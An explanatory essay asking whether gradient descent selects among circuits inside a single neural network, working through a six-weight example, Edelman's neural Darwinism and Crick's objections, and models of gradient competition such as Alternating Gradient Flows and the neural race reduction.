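# Selection among circuits and subnetworks inside a single network during gradient descent

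## What does it mean to say that parts of a network are selected?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training is the procedure that adjusts them. The usual procedure, gradient descent, works on one network rather than a population, so it looks quite unlike natural selection, in which some members of a population leave more descendants than others. Some researchers still describe training as a kind of selection among partial solutions to the task within the single network. On their account, many partial solutions exist at once and compete, and a few come to dominate. Whether that description is fair depends on what happens to the parts of a network during training and on how strictly one defines "selection".

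### A network with six weights

One network small enough to work out by hand takes as input a picture of two pixels, left and right, each either dark (0) or bright (1). It should output 1 when the left pixel is bright and the right one is dark, and 0 for every other picture. The network has two units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies the two pixels by its own pair of numbers, adds the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network then multiplies what each unit passes on by another number and adds the two results to get its output. These six multipliers, two into each unit and one out of each, are the network's *weights*.

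Suppose the weights into one unit are 1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. That unit is active only when left is brighter than right, so call it the contrast unit. The weights into the other are 1 and 0, which makes it active whenever the left pixel is bright, whatever the right one does. Call it the brightness unit. Both output weights start at 0.3, which gives

output = 0.3 × max(0, left − right) + 0.3 × max(0, left)

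A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "left is brighter than right". In large networks, a feature often corresponds to a direction in the activations (a pattern of activity across many units) rather than to a single unit. A *circuit* is a set of connected units and weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. The contrast unit and its three weights are an example. A *subnetwork* is what remains of a network after some weights or units are removed or set to zero. Deleting the brightness unit and raising the contrast unit's output weight to 1 leaves a subnetwork that gives the right answer for all four possible pictures.

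Training also needs a measure of error, the *loss*. Let it be half the sum of the squared errors on two training pictures, one with only the left pixel bright (target 1) and one with both bright (target 0). The network's outputs are 0.6 and 0.3, so it is off by 0.4 and 0.3, and the loss is 0.125. For every weight, *gradient descent* computes how steeply the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little, and then moves all the weights at once in the downhill direction:

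new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. With a rate of 0.1, the contrast unit's output weight goes from 0.30 to 0.34 and the brightness unit's only to 0.31. The brightness unit helps on one picture and hurts on the other, so the two pictures change its weight in opposite directions, and the changes mostly cancel. The loss falls to about 0.108. Real training repeats such steps many times, usually with a random sample of the data at each step, which is why it is called *stochastic* gradient descent.

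Many training runs add *weight decay*, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero. For example, each step might multiply every weight by 0.999 on top of the ordinary update. A weight that doesn't affect the loss has a gradient of zero, so without decay it would not change. With this decay, it loses half its size in about 700 steps. A weight keeps its size only if the ordinary updates continue to push it away from zero.

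### Selecting from a set of one

The usual test for evolution by natural selection is the biologist Richard Lewontin's set of three conditions, which *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) restates. The first is variation, meaning that individuals in a population differ. The second is that these differences lead to different rates of survival and reproduction. The third is inheritance, meaning that offspring resemble their parents in the traits that made the parents succeed. Finches with different beaks meet all three if small beaks help a bird to survive and small-beaked birds have small-beaked chicks.

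The six-weight network seems to meet none of them. It has only one list of six numbers, so there are no individuals to differ. Even if each new list counts as the offspring of the one before, every list has exactly one successor, so none leaves more offspring than another. The resemblance between successive lists doesn't help either, because there are no competing lines of descent for it to keep apart. An evolutionary algorithm would make a hundred altered copies of the list, measure the loss of each and breed from the best. Gradient descent instead uses calculus to find a direction that reduces the loss, and moves the single list that way.

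Improvement does not require a population. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, asked on the discussion forum LessWrong why people compare the two processes so often, and one answer proposed a single *E. coli* bacterium as a better analogue for gradient descent. The cell alternates between swimming roughly straight and tumbling at random, and it spends more time swimming straight when it meets more of the chemicals that attract it. This is enough to bring it to food without any selection among bacteria.

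Arthur thinks that something worth calling selection can still happen in a set of one. Arthur proposes *cumulative selection*, which requires a thing whose features vary at random, some states that last longer than others, and variation slow enough not to wipe out earlier gains. The illustration is a single combination lock of 23 letter wheels, which is never copied. Re-spinning all the wheels every second would take around 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase, but fixing each wheel as soon as it shows the right letter cuts this to about ten minutes. Arthur then applies the scheme to neural networks, where the weights are the features and settings close to the optimum last longer because the slopes there are small.

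Gradient descent differs from the lock in one important way. The lock's wheels spin blindly, and all the progress comes from keeping what happens to be right. A gradient step already points downhill before anything has had the chance to persist or disappear, and the only random element is which data the step uses. Even if one accepted the scheme, it would make the whole network a thing that undergoes selection, and would give no reason to treat the network's parts as competing with one another.

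### Where could the candidates be?

In *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, posted on LessWrong on 12 May 2026, Raymond Douglas distinguishes things that reach an outcome by predicting how to get there from things that a process has selected for reaching it. Douglas draws this distinction because something selected for an outcome need not intend that outcome, and may do badly in unfamiliar conditions. The post's examples of selective processes include bacteria developing antibiotic resistance and gradient descent on Atari games.

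One commenter objected to that entry because gradient descent has no pool of candidates and no acceptance or rejection, at least not in any straightforward way. In the other examples, a population varies, loses some of its members, and is left with more of some quality. The commenter added that the difference may be more than verbal, since evolutionary methods reportedly produce different behaviour from gradient descent when used to train a language model.

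Another commenter took the pool to be the possible steps. Countless small moves are possible from any setting of the weights, and one can view gradient descent as letting them compete on how much each would lower the loss nearby. This description is harmless, but the pool is imaginary in the six-weight network, because the calculation produced one step and nobody tried the others. Demski, in an earlier forum post, *Selection vs Control*, uses almost the same point to divide optimisation into two kinds. Selection picks among possibilities that it can actually try out, while control follows a single path, like a heat-seeking missile, and its alternatives are only hypothetical. Demski does count stochastic gradient descent as selection, but what it selects among is then whole settings of the weights, tried one after another. Deciding which setting to try next looks to Demski more like control.

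A third commenter suggested that gradient descent might apply a selection pressure to circuits that already exist in the network's random starting weights, with some fine-tuning. The commenter thought this would explain why most weights are zero after training, and also the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that could train just as well alone. Someone replied that, as far as they knew, this was false. They probably meant the remark about zeros. If so, they were right, because ordinary training leaves most weights small but not zero, and engineers who want a sparse network usually remove the small ones afterwards. But the suggestion about circuits does not depend on most weights being zero.

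It also has an advantage over the pool of steps, because its candidates exist. The contrast unit and the brightness unit are both there from the start, and they gain at different rates because they compute different things. So variation and differences in success, which were missing at the level of the whole weight list, are present among its parts, but inheritance is still missing. Another worry is how much the account depends on the claim that the circuits "already exist". Arthur distinguishes cumulative selection from a sieve, which can only filter a fixed stock. Training that only picked out ready-made circuits would be a sieve, and anything new would have to come from the fine-tuning that the commenter mentions in passing.

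The same idea has a longer history in neuroscience, where neural Darwinism applied it to groups of neurons in the brain. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) turned it into a testable hypothesis about artificial networks. They propose that a network at initialisation contains many solutions, which compete under limited resources until the "fittest" prevail. They trained networks on modular addition (where the total wraps round, as on a clock face) and found several candidate representations early on but only a few at the end. Representations with a strong initial signal and large gradients were more likely to survive.

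In *Pruning as Evolution*, Shah and Khan (2026) borrow more from biology. They treat each unit or other group of weights as a population and give it a "population mass", a number that multiplies the group's weights and rises or falls with the group's fitness. A group goes extinct when its mass decays toward zero. Ordinary networks have no such number, so the model cannot by itself show that ordinary training involves populations. The test results also give the extinction account little support. A network with 768 such units recognised handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. Removing 35% of the units after training lowered accuracy to about 95.5%, and removing half lowered it to about 88%, so many of the units in that half were evidently still contributing.

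### Three claims of rising strength

"Selected" can mean quite different things in these discussions, and it helps to give the meanings names.

*Unequal growth*, the weakest claim, is that some parts of the network gain influence faster than others. A single step of the example shows this, since one output weight grew by 0.04 and the other by 0.01. Hardly anyone would dispute that this happens in real networks. But the claim implies very little, since two plants in separate pots also grow at different rates.

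*Differential retention* adds two requirements. The parts must affect one another's chances of persisting, and they must persist or vanish because of what they do, though nothing copies them. The small network can meet both when the four weights into the units are fixed and only the two output weights are trained, without weight decay. Alone, the brightness unit would settle at an output weight of 0.5, the best available compromise between the two pictures. Beside the contrast unit, its weight climbs to about 0.31 and then declines. After a hundred steps it is 0.01, while the contrast unit's is 0.99, because the contrast unit does the same job better and makes the brightness unit useless. The weathering of granite into sand, an example that Arthur takes from the literature on persistence, presumably fails the first requirement, since quartz outlasts feldspar without taking anything from it.

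Fixing those four weights made the example simpler than real training. When all six weights can change, the first step also moves the weight from the right pixel into the brightness unit from 0 to −0.009, so the unit begins to respond very slightly to contrast. Training changes the unit itself, whereas natural selection doesn't change an individual finch's beak. In a real network, it may therefore be hard to tell whether a candidate lost to its rival or turned into it.

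*Reproduction with inheritance* is the strong claim, which Lewontin's conditions describe. It holds that variants are copied at different rates and that the copies resemble their sources. Gradient descent has no such operation, since no step copies the contrast unit's weights into a new unit. Arthur, who wants a wider notion of selection, concedes that biologists could reasonably keep the word "evolution" for processes with populations, reproduction and inheritance. Anyone who makes the strong claim about circuits has to find something inside the network that serves as copying.

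The choice among these claims matters because people draw conclusions about selected things that they would not draw about things that merely grew. For example, they say that a heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping kept earlier hearts in existence, and that a successful variant may entrench itself by changing the conditions for its rivals. Whether such conclusions apply to a circuit in a trained network depends on which kind of selection, if any, produced it.

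## What did neural Darwinism claim, and why was it disputed?

Neuroscientists were arguing about selection among the parts of the brain decades before the recent work on gradient descent. The American biologist Gerald Edelman proposed in 1978 that experience selects among groups of neurons, and he set out the theory in his 1987 book, *Neural Darwinism*. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and later moved into brain research, attacked the book in 1989, and his main objection applies at least as well to artificial networks.

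### From antibodies to neurons

Edelman had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of antibodies, and he modeled his theory on immunology. Some immunologists once thought that an invading molecule instructs the body how to make a matching antibody. According to the theory of clonal selection, which replaced that view, the body makes immune cells with a great variety of receptors in advance, and the few whose receptors happen to fit the invader then multiply.

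Edelman wanted a similar account of the brain. His review article *Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1993), which shares its title with his book, started from two observations. The fine wiring of the brain varies between individuals far more than an engineer would tolerate in a machine, and the world does not come divided into labelled objects, so an animal has to find useful categories for itself. Edelman thought the variation made this possible because it gave experience something to select from.

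The first stage in the theory occurs mostly before and shortly after birth. Neurons divide, migrate, stick to one another, grow branches and often die. Genes influence these processes but don't specify every connection, so each region develops many groups of neurons that differ in their wiring. Each group contains hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Edelman called the full set of groups the *primary repertoire*.

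Experience then selects from this stock as the animal behaves, strengthening some synapses (the connections between neurons) and weakening others, with little change in the anatomy. Groups that responded well to one kind of signal become more likely to respond to similar signals. These favoured groups and circuits form the *secondary repertoire*. Edelman was explicit that nothing reproduces in this process. He wrote that experiential selection works through "differential amplification" of populations of synapses, whereas natural selection works through differential reproduction.

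The last part of the theory explains how separate regions come to agree. The visual cortex contains many maps of what the eye sees, some specialised for colour and others for movement or form, and no master map combines them. Edelman proposed that the maps coordinate through *re-entrant signalling*, a continual exchange of signals in both directions along many parallel connections. When a red ball rolls past, groups in the colour and movement maps are active together, which strengthens the connections between them and makes them more likely to respond together later. Selection in one map therefore affects selection in the other. Edelman distinguished re-entrant signalling from feedback, which he took to correct errors in a defined output.

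To test whether the parts of the theory could work together, Edelman and his colleagues simulated a creature, Darwin III, with one movable eye and an arm with four joints. At first the arm moved in all directions. The simulation included a few built-in "values", such as that seeing is better than not seeing. To implement this value, the simulation strengthened recently active synapses whenever something stimulated the centre of the retina. With experience, the eye came to follow moving objects and the arm to reach for them. When the researchers removed the value networks, the behaviour no longer converged.

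Edelman stressed that no outside observer gave Darwin III a measure of error. Gradient descent usually depends on such a measure, and it computes a separate correction for every weight. By Edelman's standards, gradient descent looks more like instruction than selection, so anyone who sees selection in a trained artificial network can't adopt his theory as it stands.

### Groups, synapses or patterns of activity

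Edelman thought that experience mainly selects neuronal groups. He said scientists should discard the theory if such groups turned out not to exist.

Part of Edelman's evidence came from monkeys, in which damage to a nerve or repeated stimulation of the skin shifts the borders between patches of cortex that respond to different parts of the body. The borders stay sharp, at most one or two cells thick, although the incoming fibres spread much more widely. Edelman argued that if selection acted on single neurons, cells responding to different body parts should be intermingled at the borders. He also cited recordings from the visual cortex of cats, in which neighbouring neurons fired in step about 40 times a second while the cat looked at a moving bar.

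These are good reasons to think that neighbouring neurons act together, but weaker reasons to think that experience *selects* groups, because neurons that excite their neighbours would probably come to respond alike under many learning rules.

The French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux had been developing another selectionist theory, about synapses, since 1973. According to *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012), the growing brain makes more connections than it will keep, and in some places more neurons too. Many of these connections are unstable at first. Activity stabilises the ones that prove functional, and most of the surplus disappears.

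Changeux later extended the idea to learning in adults, this time with selection acting on short-lived patterns of activity rather than on synapses or fixed groups of cells. In his account, assemblies of neurons spontaneously produce many such patterns, which he called pre-representations. When sensory input resonates with one of them, the brain may store that pattern, and the rest fade.

In artificial networks, too, the candidate for selection could be a single weight, a unit, a circuit or a direction in the activations. Evidence that one of these undergoes selection does not necessarily apply to the others.

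### Almost all theories of neural nets

According to The Scientist's *University Briefs*, Crick told an audience in San Diego that the book contained some good ideas, but that readers should not infer from them that the whole book was good.

Crick objected to the talk of selection in a 1989 review titled "Neural Edelmanism". He accepted comparing the strengthening of a connection with the multiplication of an immune cell as a legitimate use of the selectionist idea. One might then speak of a "theory of synaptic selection", but, in words that Fernando and colleagues quote, this "would describe almost all theories of neural nets".

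Crick's objection, then, was that synaptic selection is trivially true. Practically every learning rule strengthens some connections and weakens others, and if that is enough for selection, calling a brain or a network selectionist doesn't distinguish it from any other that learns. The philosopher Daniel Dennett apparently had a similar complaint. *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (5 of 6)* (Fehlinger, 2000), a mailing-list essay, quotes the journalist John Horgan's summary of Dennett's view, which was that Edelman's model was a neural network and re-entry was feedback, whatever Edelman said.

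This objection applies especially clearly to a network trained by gradient descent. If, in the six-weight network, "training selected the contrast unit" means only that its output weight grew faster than the brightness unit's, then the phrase describes unequal growth, which doesn't need a Darwinian explanation.

Crick's objection therefore suggests a test for the claim that training selected a circuit. The claim should lead to a prediction that does not follow just from knowing that the weights were adjusted.

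The small network gives an example of such a prediction. When only its output weights could change, the brightness unit's weight ended up near zero. If the contrast unit displaced it, then deleting the contrast unit at that point and continuing to train should bring the brightness unit back. It does, with the weight climbing to about 0.45 within ten steps. The weight of a unit that was useless for the task would have stayed near zero. The original drop in weight is compatible with either explanation, so calling the unit "displaced" adds a testable claim about what happens when the contrast unit is removed.

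The update rule already implies the recovery, but describing it as selection could still be useful. The chemistry of finches and seeds presumably implies which beaks will become common, yet biologists still talk about selection because it lets them predict the outcome without working through the chemistry. In a network with billions of weights, a summary that let someone predict which circuits will last, without running the whole calculation, would be useful too. Experiments would have to show whether selection provides one. Ding and colleagues' finding that early signal strength and gradients were associated with survival is the kind of evidence that would help.

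Crick also objected to the idea that groups were being selected. One simulation in Edelman's book starts with a confused mass of connections in a model of the sensory cortex and ends with fairly distinct groups. Crick agreed that this showed selection of synapses, but he thought the change was too extreme to count as selection of groups. He suggested simply calling it "group formation".

This is also a serious problem for claims that training selects circuits. Training can only select a circuit that already exists, and a network with random starting weights may contain nothing recognisable as the circuit found at the end.

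Fernando and colleagues offer two answers in Edelman's defense. The first is that once neuronal groups have solidified, selection can act among them, whatever happened before. The second is that evolution also forms new units out of old ones, as when separate microbes joined to make the first complex cells. The second answer seems weaker to me, and they admit that the comparison can't be close, because neuronal groups do not reproduce.

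### What is missing without copies

Fernando and colleagues' own criticism centres on the lack of reproduction. They use the biologist John Maynard Smith's definition of a *unit of evolution*, which must multiply, pass on its traits to its copies, and occasionally pass them on with changes. Fire multiplies but doesn't pass on its traits, so it never accumulates adaptations. Neuronal groups don't multiply, so Fernando and colleagues conclude that Edelman's theory is selectionist but not Darwinian.

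They also object that Changeux's theory of synapses describes a "one-shot game". A long period of overproduction leads to a long period of pruning, and then the process ends, whereas evolution runs through many generations. Newer evidence that adult brains keep forming and removing connections weakens this objection, because repeated rounds might amount to something like generations.

The complaint applies much less to Edelman. He wrote of the "continual generation of diversity", and Fernando and colleagues grant that his theory has a way to produce and test new variants. But the theory has no way for a group that has found a good pattern to pass it to another group.

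Fernando and colleagues explain why this matters with the example of robots searching for the highest peak in a mountain range. If the robots work independently, one that gets stuck on a small hill is wasted. With competition, robots on higher ground take more of the exploratory steps but don't share their positions. Fernando and colleagues place the theories of Edelman and Changeux in this category, along with reinforcement learning. With copying, a robot on high ground can recruit the others to its location, and all of them can explore from there.

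They compared these strategies on a real design problem, finding a controller to steer a robot with a camera towards a white triangle rather than a rectangle under very variable lighting. Each method had 8 million evaluations, and a perfect controller scored 1. An evolutionary algorithm with copying found a perfect controller in all 85 runs. Without copying, the same algorithm still gave better candidates more of the search effort, but it averaged 0.38. Simple hill-climbers that restarted from random points averaged 0.15 or less.

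Since the first two methods differed only in copying, the gap between their results is good evidence that copying helped. But the researchers had picked a problem with noisy scores and few good regions, far apart, and they note that hill-climbing can do as well or better on smoother problems. All the methods also made random changes and tested them. Gradient descent instead calculates which direction to change in, so we can't tell from this experiment how much it would gain from copying.

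Another advantage of copying, which Van Belle pointed out in 1997, is that the original survives while an altered copy is tested. He argued that without this safeguard, neural Darwinism amounts to random search. Fernando and colleagues think he went too far, because several learning methods improve without memory of their earlier states. Ordinary gradient descent also improves without such memory.

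A network can therefore improve without copying its parts, but then one part's success has no direct way to spread to others. So the strong claim, that circuits reproduce with inheritance, leads to a distinct prediction. Useful circuits should reappear elsewhere in the network, and the later versions should resemble the earlier ones because they inherited their structure, rather than because both learned from the same data.

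### Could a brain copy its circuits?

Fernando and colleagues still held a Darwinian view of the brain. They proposed the *neuronal replicator hypothesis*, in which patterns in the brain actually copy themselves, with variation, from one place to another.

Adams proposed in 1998 that a synapse replicates when it strengthens, so a synapse that starts releasing two packets of transmitter instead of one has copied itself. Fernando and colleagues object that in evolution the two copies normally separate, and each can then vary and succeed or fail independently. A stronger synapse is still one synapse. The same objection applies to a weight that grows from 0.3 to 0.6. Adams also imagined synapses that form new connections to other neurons, which is closer to what evolution does.

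*Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* (2008) made a more ambitious proposal, that a circuit in one layer of neurons could be copied to another layer. In the proposed mechanism, each neuron in the first layer, A, sends a connection to its counterpart in the second layer, B, whose neurons are only weakly connected to one another. If neuron A1 excites A2, A1 tends to fire just before A2, so B1 tends to fire just before B2. Many synapses strengthen when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaken when the order is reversed. The connection from B1 to B2 therefore strengthens, and the wiring of B gradually comes to resemble the wiring of A.

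Different circuits can produce the same firing statistics, and the number of such circuits grows quickly as circuits get larger. To deal with this problem, the early simulations included neurons that corrected mistaken connections. The simulations evolved networks of 20 to 30 neurons towards a desired wiring pattern by letting the network closest to the target copy itself.

Other proposals copy patterns of activity without changing the wiring. William Calvin suggested that firing patterns could spread across hexagonal patches of cortex, but Fernando and colleagues found no evidence for the ring of activation that his mechanism needs around each neuron. They built a simpler model from neurons that can stay either on or off. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* describes a network that copies a whole stored memory at once.

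Fernando and colleagues wrote that "for the time being we do not know" whether units of evolution exist in the brain, and they called their models toys. In support of the hypothesis, they cited work on neurons that acquire the response characteristics of other neurons, which is a very limited kind of copying from one cell to another. They also cited experiments in which patterns of activity left lasting changes in the connections between cells. These experiments show that one ingredient of the mechanism works, but not that the wiring of one circuit reappears in another. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, a later modelling paper sympathetic to the hypothesis, acknowledged that the hypothesis still had no experimental verification.

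### Selection without a replicator

Edelman replied to Crick in one sentence of the 1993 review. He wrote that the critics had misconceptions about the nature of selection and referred readers to the evolutionary biologist Richard Michod.

Michod was surprised that Crick found no worthwhile analogy between Edelman's theory and natural selection, because Michod thought the analogy was quite close. In natural selection, differences between organisms lead to differences in reproductive success, which the rules of genetics turn into a change in the population. In Edelman's theory, neuronal groups that differ from one another also differ in how they first respond to a stimulus. The rules of synaptic change turn these differences in response into different chances of responding again, which take the place of offspring in the analogy.

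Fernando and colleagues agree that this counts as selection in the very general sense used by the theorist George Price. His equation describes how the average value of a trait changes, and it does not require anything to reproduce. *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* defends Edelman more directly. It interprets Crick's complaint as being that the theory lacks a replicator, and replies that the theory needs only a repertoire of possible behaviours from which the organism can choose. It also concedes that the theory is not evolutionary and that the name "Neural Darwinism" may have been unfortunate.

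This is a reasonable answer to the demand for copying, and retention without reproduction may be enough for some purposes, such as giving a part a function. But it makes Crick's charge of triviality harder to answer. Price said his equation applies to choosing a radio station by turning a dial as readily as to evolution. A sense of selection that wide certainly covers Edelman's neuronal groups, but it also covers nearly every other theory of learning.

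A defender who gives up copying therefore has to show that the groups affect one another's chances of persisting, as differential retention requires. In Edelman's models, for example, inputs from different areas of skin compete for the same cortical neurons. It is hard to check what such competition contributes in a living brain, because nobody can raise the same animal both with and without a certain group of neurons. With an artificial network, a researcher can return to the same starting weights, remove one candidate, train on the same data in the same order, and see what happens to its rivals.

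## Why do parts of a network compete for the gradient?

In the six-weight network, the contrast unit keeps the brightness unit small, even though gradient descent moves each weight according to its own slope and never compares the two units. The units compete through these slopes because every part of the network trains on the same remaining error, and because in most networks a part that is already large grows faster than a small one.

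### One residual for every part

The *residual* for each training example is the target minus the network's current output. In the small network, it starts at 0.4 for the picture with only the left pixel bright and at −0.3 for the picture with both pixels bright.

Training pushes on a unit's output weight by an amount equal to the residual on each example times the unit's output for that example, summed over the examples. The residual is 0.4 on the first picture and −0.3 on the second. The contrast unit outputs 1 for the first picture and 0 for the second, so the push on its weight is 0.4. The brightness unit outputs 1 for both, so the push on its weight is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

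Neither sum contains a term for the other unit. But as the contrast unit's weight grows, the residual on the first picture shrinks, which weakens the push on the brightness unit. Once the contrast unit's weight reaches about 0.37, the negative residual outweighs the positive one and the brightness unit's weight begins to fall.

The same sum gives the interaction between any two parts. When one part's weight grows a little, the residual on each example falls in proportion to that part's output on that example. The push on another part therefore falls in proportion to the product of the two parts' outputs, summed over the examples. Two parts compete when they respond alike to the same examples, in the sense that growth in one reduces the push on the other. If they respond to different examples, they don't affect each other through the residual. If their outputs tend to have opposite signs,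 growth in one increases the push on the other.

### Growth that depends on size

Sharing a residual does not by itself produce a clear winner. Suppose two single weights, a and b, jointly fit a target of 1 with the output 2a + b. Treating training as continuous, and writing r for the residual 1 − 2a − b, gradient descent gives

da/dt = 2r and db/dt = r

If both weights start near zero, a increases twice as much as b, and they end at about 0.4 and 0.2. Their contributions to the output, 2a and b, are then about 0.8 and 0.2, so the less useful weight, b, still contributes a fifth of the output.

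In a network with more than one layer, though, the signal passes through one weight after another, so a part's contribution is usually a product of weights. The gradient for each weight then contains the others as factors. If a unit's output weight is only 0.01, changing its input weights hardly affects the network's output, so training hardly moves them.

Now let a and b each be the product of two equal weights. If each weight in a is u, then a = u², each weight changes at the rate 2ur, and a itself changes at 2u × 2ur. The same calculation for b gives

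da/dt = 4ar and db/dt = 2br

Each part now grows in proportion to its own size, at a rate set by the residual. The rate for a is always twice the rate for b, so a quadruples whenever b doubles. Growth of this kind also appears in the replicator equation of evolutionary biology.

When a and b both start at 0.001, b has grown about 16-fold by the time a has grown 250-fold to 0.25 and covers half the target. Training ends with a at about 0.489 and b at 0.022, so their contributions are roughly 0.98 and 0.02. When both start at 0.1, the two parts are exactly as useful as before, but their growth has much less room to compound. a only quadruples and b only doubles, so the final contributions are 0.8 and 0.2.

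With longer products, an early lead can widen even between equally useful parts. Suppose the output is a + b, where a starts at 0.008 and b at 0.001. If each part is a product of two equal weights, both grow at the same percentage rate, so a stays 8 times as large as b. If each is a product of three equal weights, its percentage growth rate is proportional to its cube root. The cube roots of the starting values are 0.2 and 0.1, so a starts out growing at twice the percentage rate of b, and its advantage increases from there. By the end, a is about 0.995 and b is about 0.0046, a ratio of about 215 to 1.

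A part of the network may dominate because it is more useful or because it had a head start, and the head start matters more in deeper networks.

The losing part in these examples doesn't disappear. In the first case, b finishes 22 times larger than it began. Weight decay can make the losing part shrink away, an effect called differential retention. Suppose it shrinks every weight at a rate of 1% per unit of time in the example with the output 2a + b. The more useful part, a, can hold its size when the residual is only 0.005, while b needs a residual of 0.01. Once a has brought the residual down to 0.005, b shrinks steadily, losing half its size about every 70 units of time. Without a, b would have stayed at 0.99.

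### Alternating Gradient Flows

In these examples, the two parts already computed something useful. The neurons of a real network start with random weights, so each one must begin to compute something useful as well as grow. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes both processes for networks with one hidden layer whose weights start very close to zero. It studies gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

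A neuron is *dormant* while its weights are near zero and it contributes almost nothing to the output, and *active* once its weights are large enough to affect the output. All neurons begin dormant. When the active neurons have fitted the target as well as they can and the rest are still dormant, the gradient is almost zero, although the loss is not at its minimum. Training stays near this *saddle point* until another neuron becomes active.

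Which neuron comes next depends on its *utility*:

U(θ; r) = average over examples of (the neuron's output × the residual)

Here θ stands for all the neuron's weights, and r is the residual left by the active neurons. Utility is high when the neuron's output is positive where the network's output is too low and negative where the network's output is too high.

The analysis splits θ into its size, ‖θ‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and its direction, θ̄, which is θ divided by its size. The two change as follows:

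dθ̄/dt = η × ‖θ‖^(κ−2) × P∇U(θ̄; r)

d‖θ‖/dt = η × κ × ‖θ‖^(κ−1) × U(θ̄; r)

The learning rate is η, and ∇U is the direction in which utility rises most steeply. P keeps only the component of ∇U perpendicular to θ̄, because the rest would change the neuron's size and not its direction. κ is roughly the number of small weights multiplied together in the neuron's output. It is 2 for a linear neuron, which multiplies an input weight by an output weight, and 3 for one that squares its weighted input.

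The equation for a neuron's size has one more factor of ‖θ‖ than the equation for its direction. This factor is small when the neuron is small, so the neuron turns toward a direction of high utility long before it grows enough to noticeably affect the output. Because dormant neurons contribute almost nothing to the output, they barely change the residual. They therefore evolve independently of one another and do not yet compete.

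A neuron becomes active when its size reaches about 1. Kunin and colleagues calculate this *jump time* by adding up κU over time, a running total that they call accumulated utility. The jump comes when the total reaches c/η, where

c = −ln(starting size) if κ = 2

c = (starting size^(2−κ) − 1) / (κ − 2) if κ > 2

With a starting size of 0.001, c is about 6.9 when κ is 2 and 999 when κ is 3. Doubling the starting size lowers c by a tenth when κ is 2 and by half when κ is 3. A head start therefore matters far more when κ is larger, just as it matters far more for a product of three weights than for a product of two.

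For the two-part example with starts of 0.001, the formula gives a jump time of about 1.6 for part a. It gives about 3.1 for part b, provided the residual stays near 1 until then. But part a jumps first and removes most of the residual, so part b's accumulated utility almost stops rising and part b never becomes active.

The full method alternates between two steps. In the first, the dormant neurons turn and accumulate utility while the loss stays nearly flat, until one of them reaches the threshold and joins the active neurons. In the second, the active neurons jointly reduce the loss as far as they can, and it drops quickly. This leaves a new residual, which changes the utility of every direction for the neurons that are still dormant, and they begin turning again. The resulting loss curve looks like a staircase. The process stops when no dormant neurons remain or the loss has reached a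 local minimum. An active neuron can also become dormant again if training brings its weights back near zero.

In this account, active neurons influence dormant ones, but not the other way around. A component that loses one round of the competition can still win a later one by learning something else. Kunin and colleagues describe such a race among the attention heads of a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a sequence. Each dormant head turns toward the largest pattern of variation in the data that no active head has captured. When one head activates and learns that pattern, the others turn toward the next largest.

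Active neurons don't always compete. Kunin and colleagues argue that in a network learning modular addition, groups of neurons tuned to different frequencies reduce the loss independently because they fit unrelated parts of the target.

It is unclear how much of this holds for networks in general. Kunin and colleagues proved that for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, their method gives the same sequence of jumps as gradient flow in the limit as the starting weights shrink toward zero. In their other cases, the predictions closely matched simulated training, but they have no general proof. The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, and they acknowledge that loss curves in practice often show no visible steps. They conjecture that a smooth curve may consist of many small steps blurred together.

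*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to networks that learn to combine a sequence of operations, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube. These networks also learn the task one component at a time, in an order that depends on how the researchers encode the operations as numbers. The analysis of training again covers networks with one hidden layer.

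Conversely, a loss curve that falls in steps doesn't prove that neurons are competing. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, compare three older explanations for plateaus and sudden drops, one of which applies to networks whose internal features hardly change. In their own analysis of very wide networks, each new stage corresponds to a higher-degree polynomial in the network's approximation of the target, rather than to one newly active neuron. They also found cases where this order breaks down, for example when the target lacks some lower-degree terms.

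### Races between whole pathways

The idea of a race is older than Alternating Gradient Flows, and earlier versions of it dealt with deeper networks. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied networks that are linear except for gates, which switch routes through the network on or off for each input. They chose the gates in advance, so training adjusted only the weights.

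A *pathway* in such a network is a route from an input to an output. The rate at which the weights on a connection change is a sum over all the pathways through it. Each pathway contributes the product of its other weights and the error still left at its output. Pathways that end at the same output share this error, and each helps to reduce it. The formula also implies that a connection on many pathways learns faster, because its sum has more terms.

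Saxe and colleagues analyzed a routing task with 10 sources of input and 10 outputs, which makes 100 possible routes. A network could have a separate hidden layer for each route or one hidden layer that all the routes share, and either arrangement can fit the training data perfectly. But the coefficient in the growth equation is 100 times larger for the shared layer than for a layer that serves a single route. They concluded that if both arrangements exist in one network, the shared one will dominate.

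They reached this conclusion by comparing the speeds of networks they had solved separately, not by solving one network that contained both arrangements, but their experiments support it. When training covered about 40% of the routes, the networks also gave correct outputs on untrained routes, as one would expect from a shared hidden layer but not from separate ones. About the same fraction was enough when the inputs were transformed photographs or handwritten digits, with 1,600 and 10,000 possible routes.

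In this task, the pathway that learned faster also generalised. But in the equations a pathway's advantage depends only on how fast it learns, so a fast pathway could just as well learn something that fails outside the training data.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, extended the approach to networks of ReLU units, like those in the six-weight example. In their equations, three correlations influence a pathway: between its input and the target, within its own input, and between its input and the inputs of the other pathways that share its output. Only the third lets one pathway's growth affect another's.

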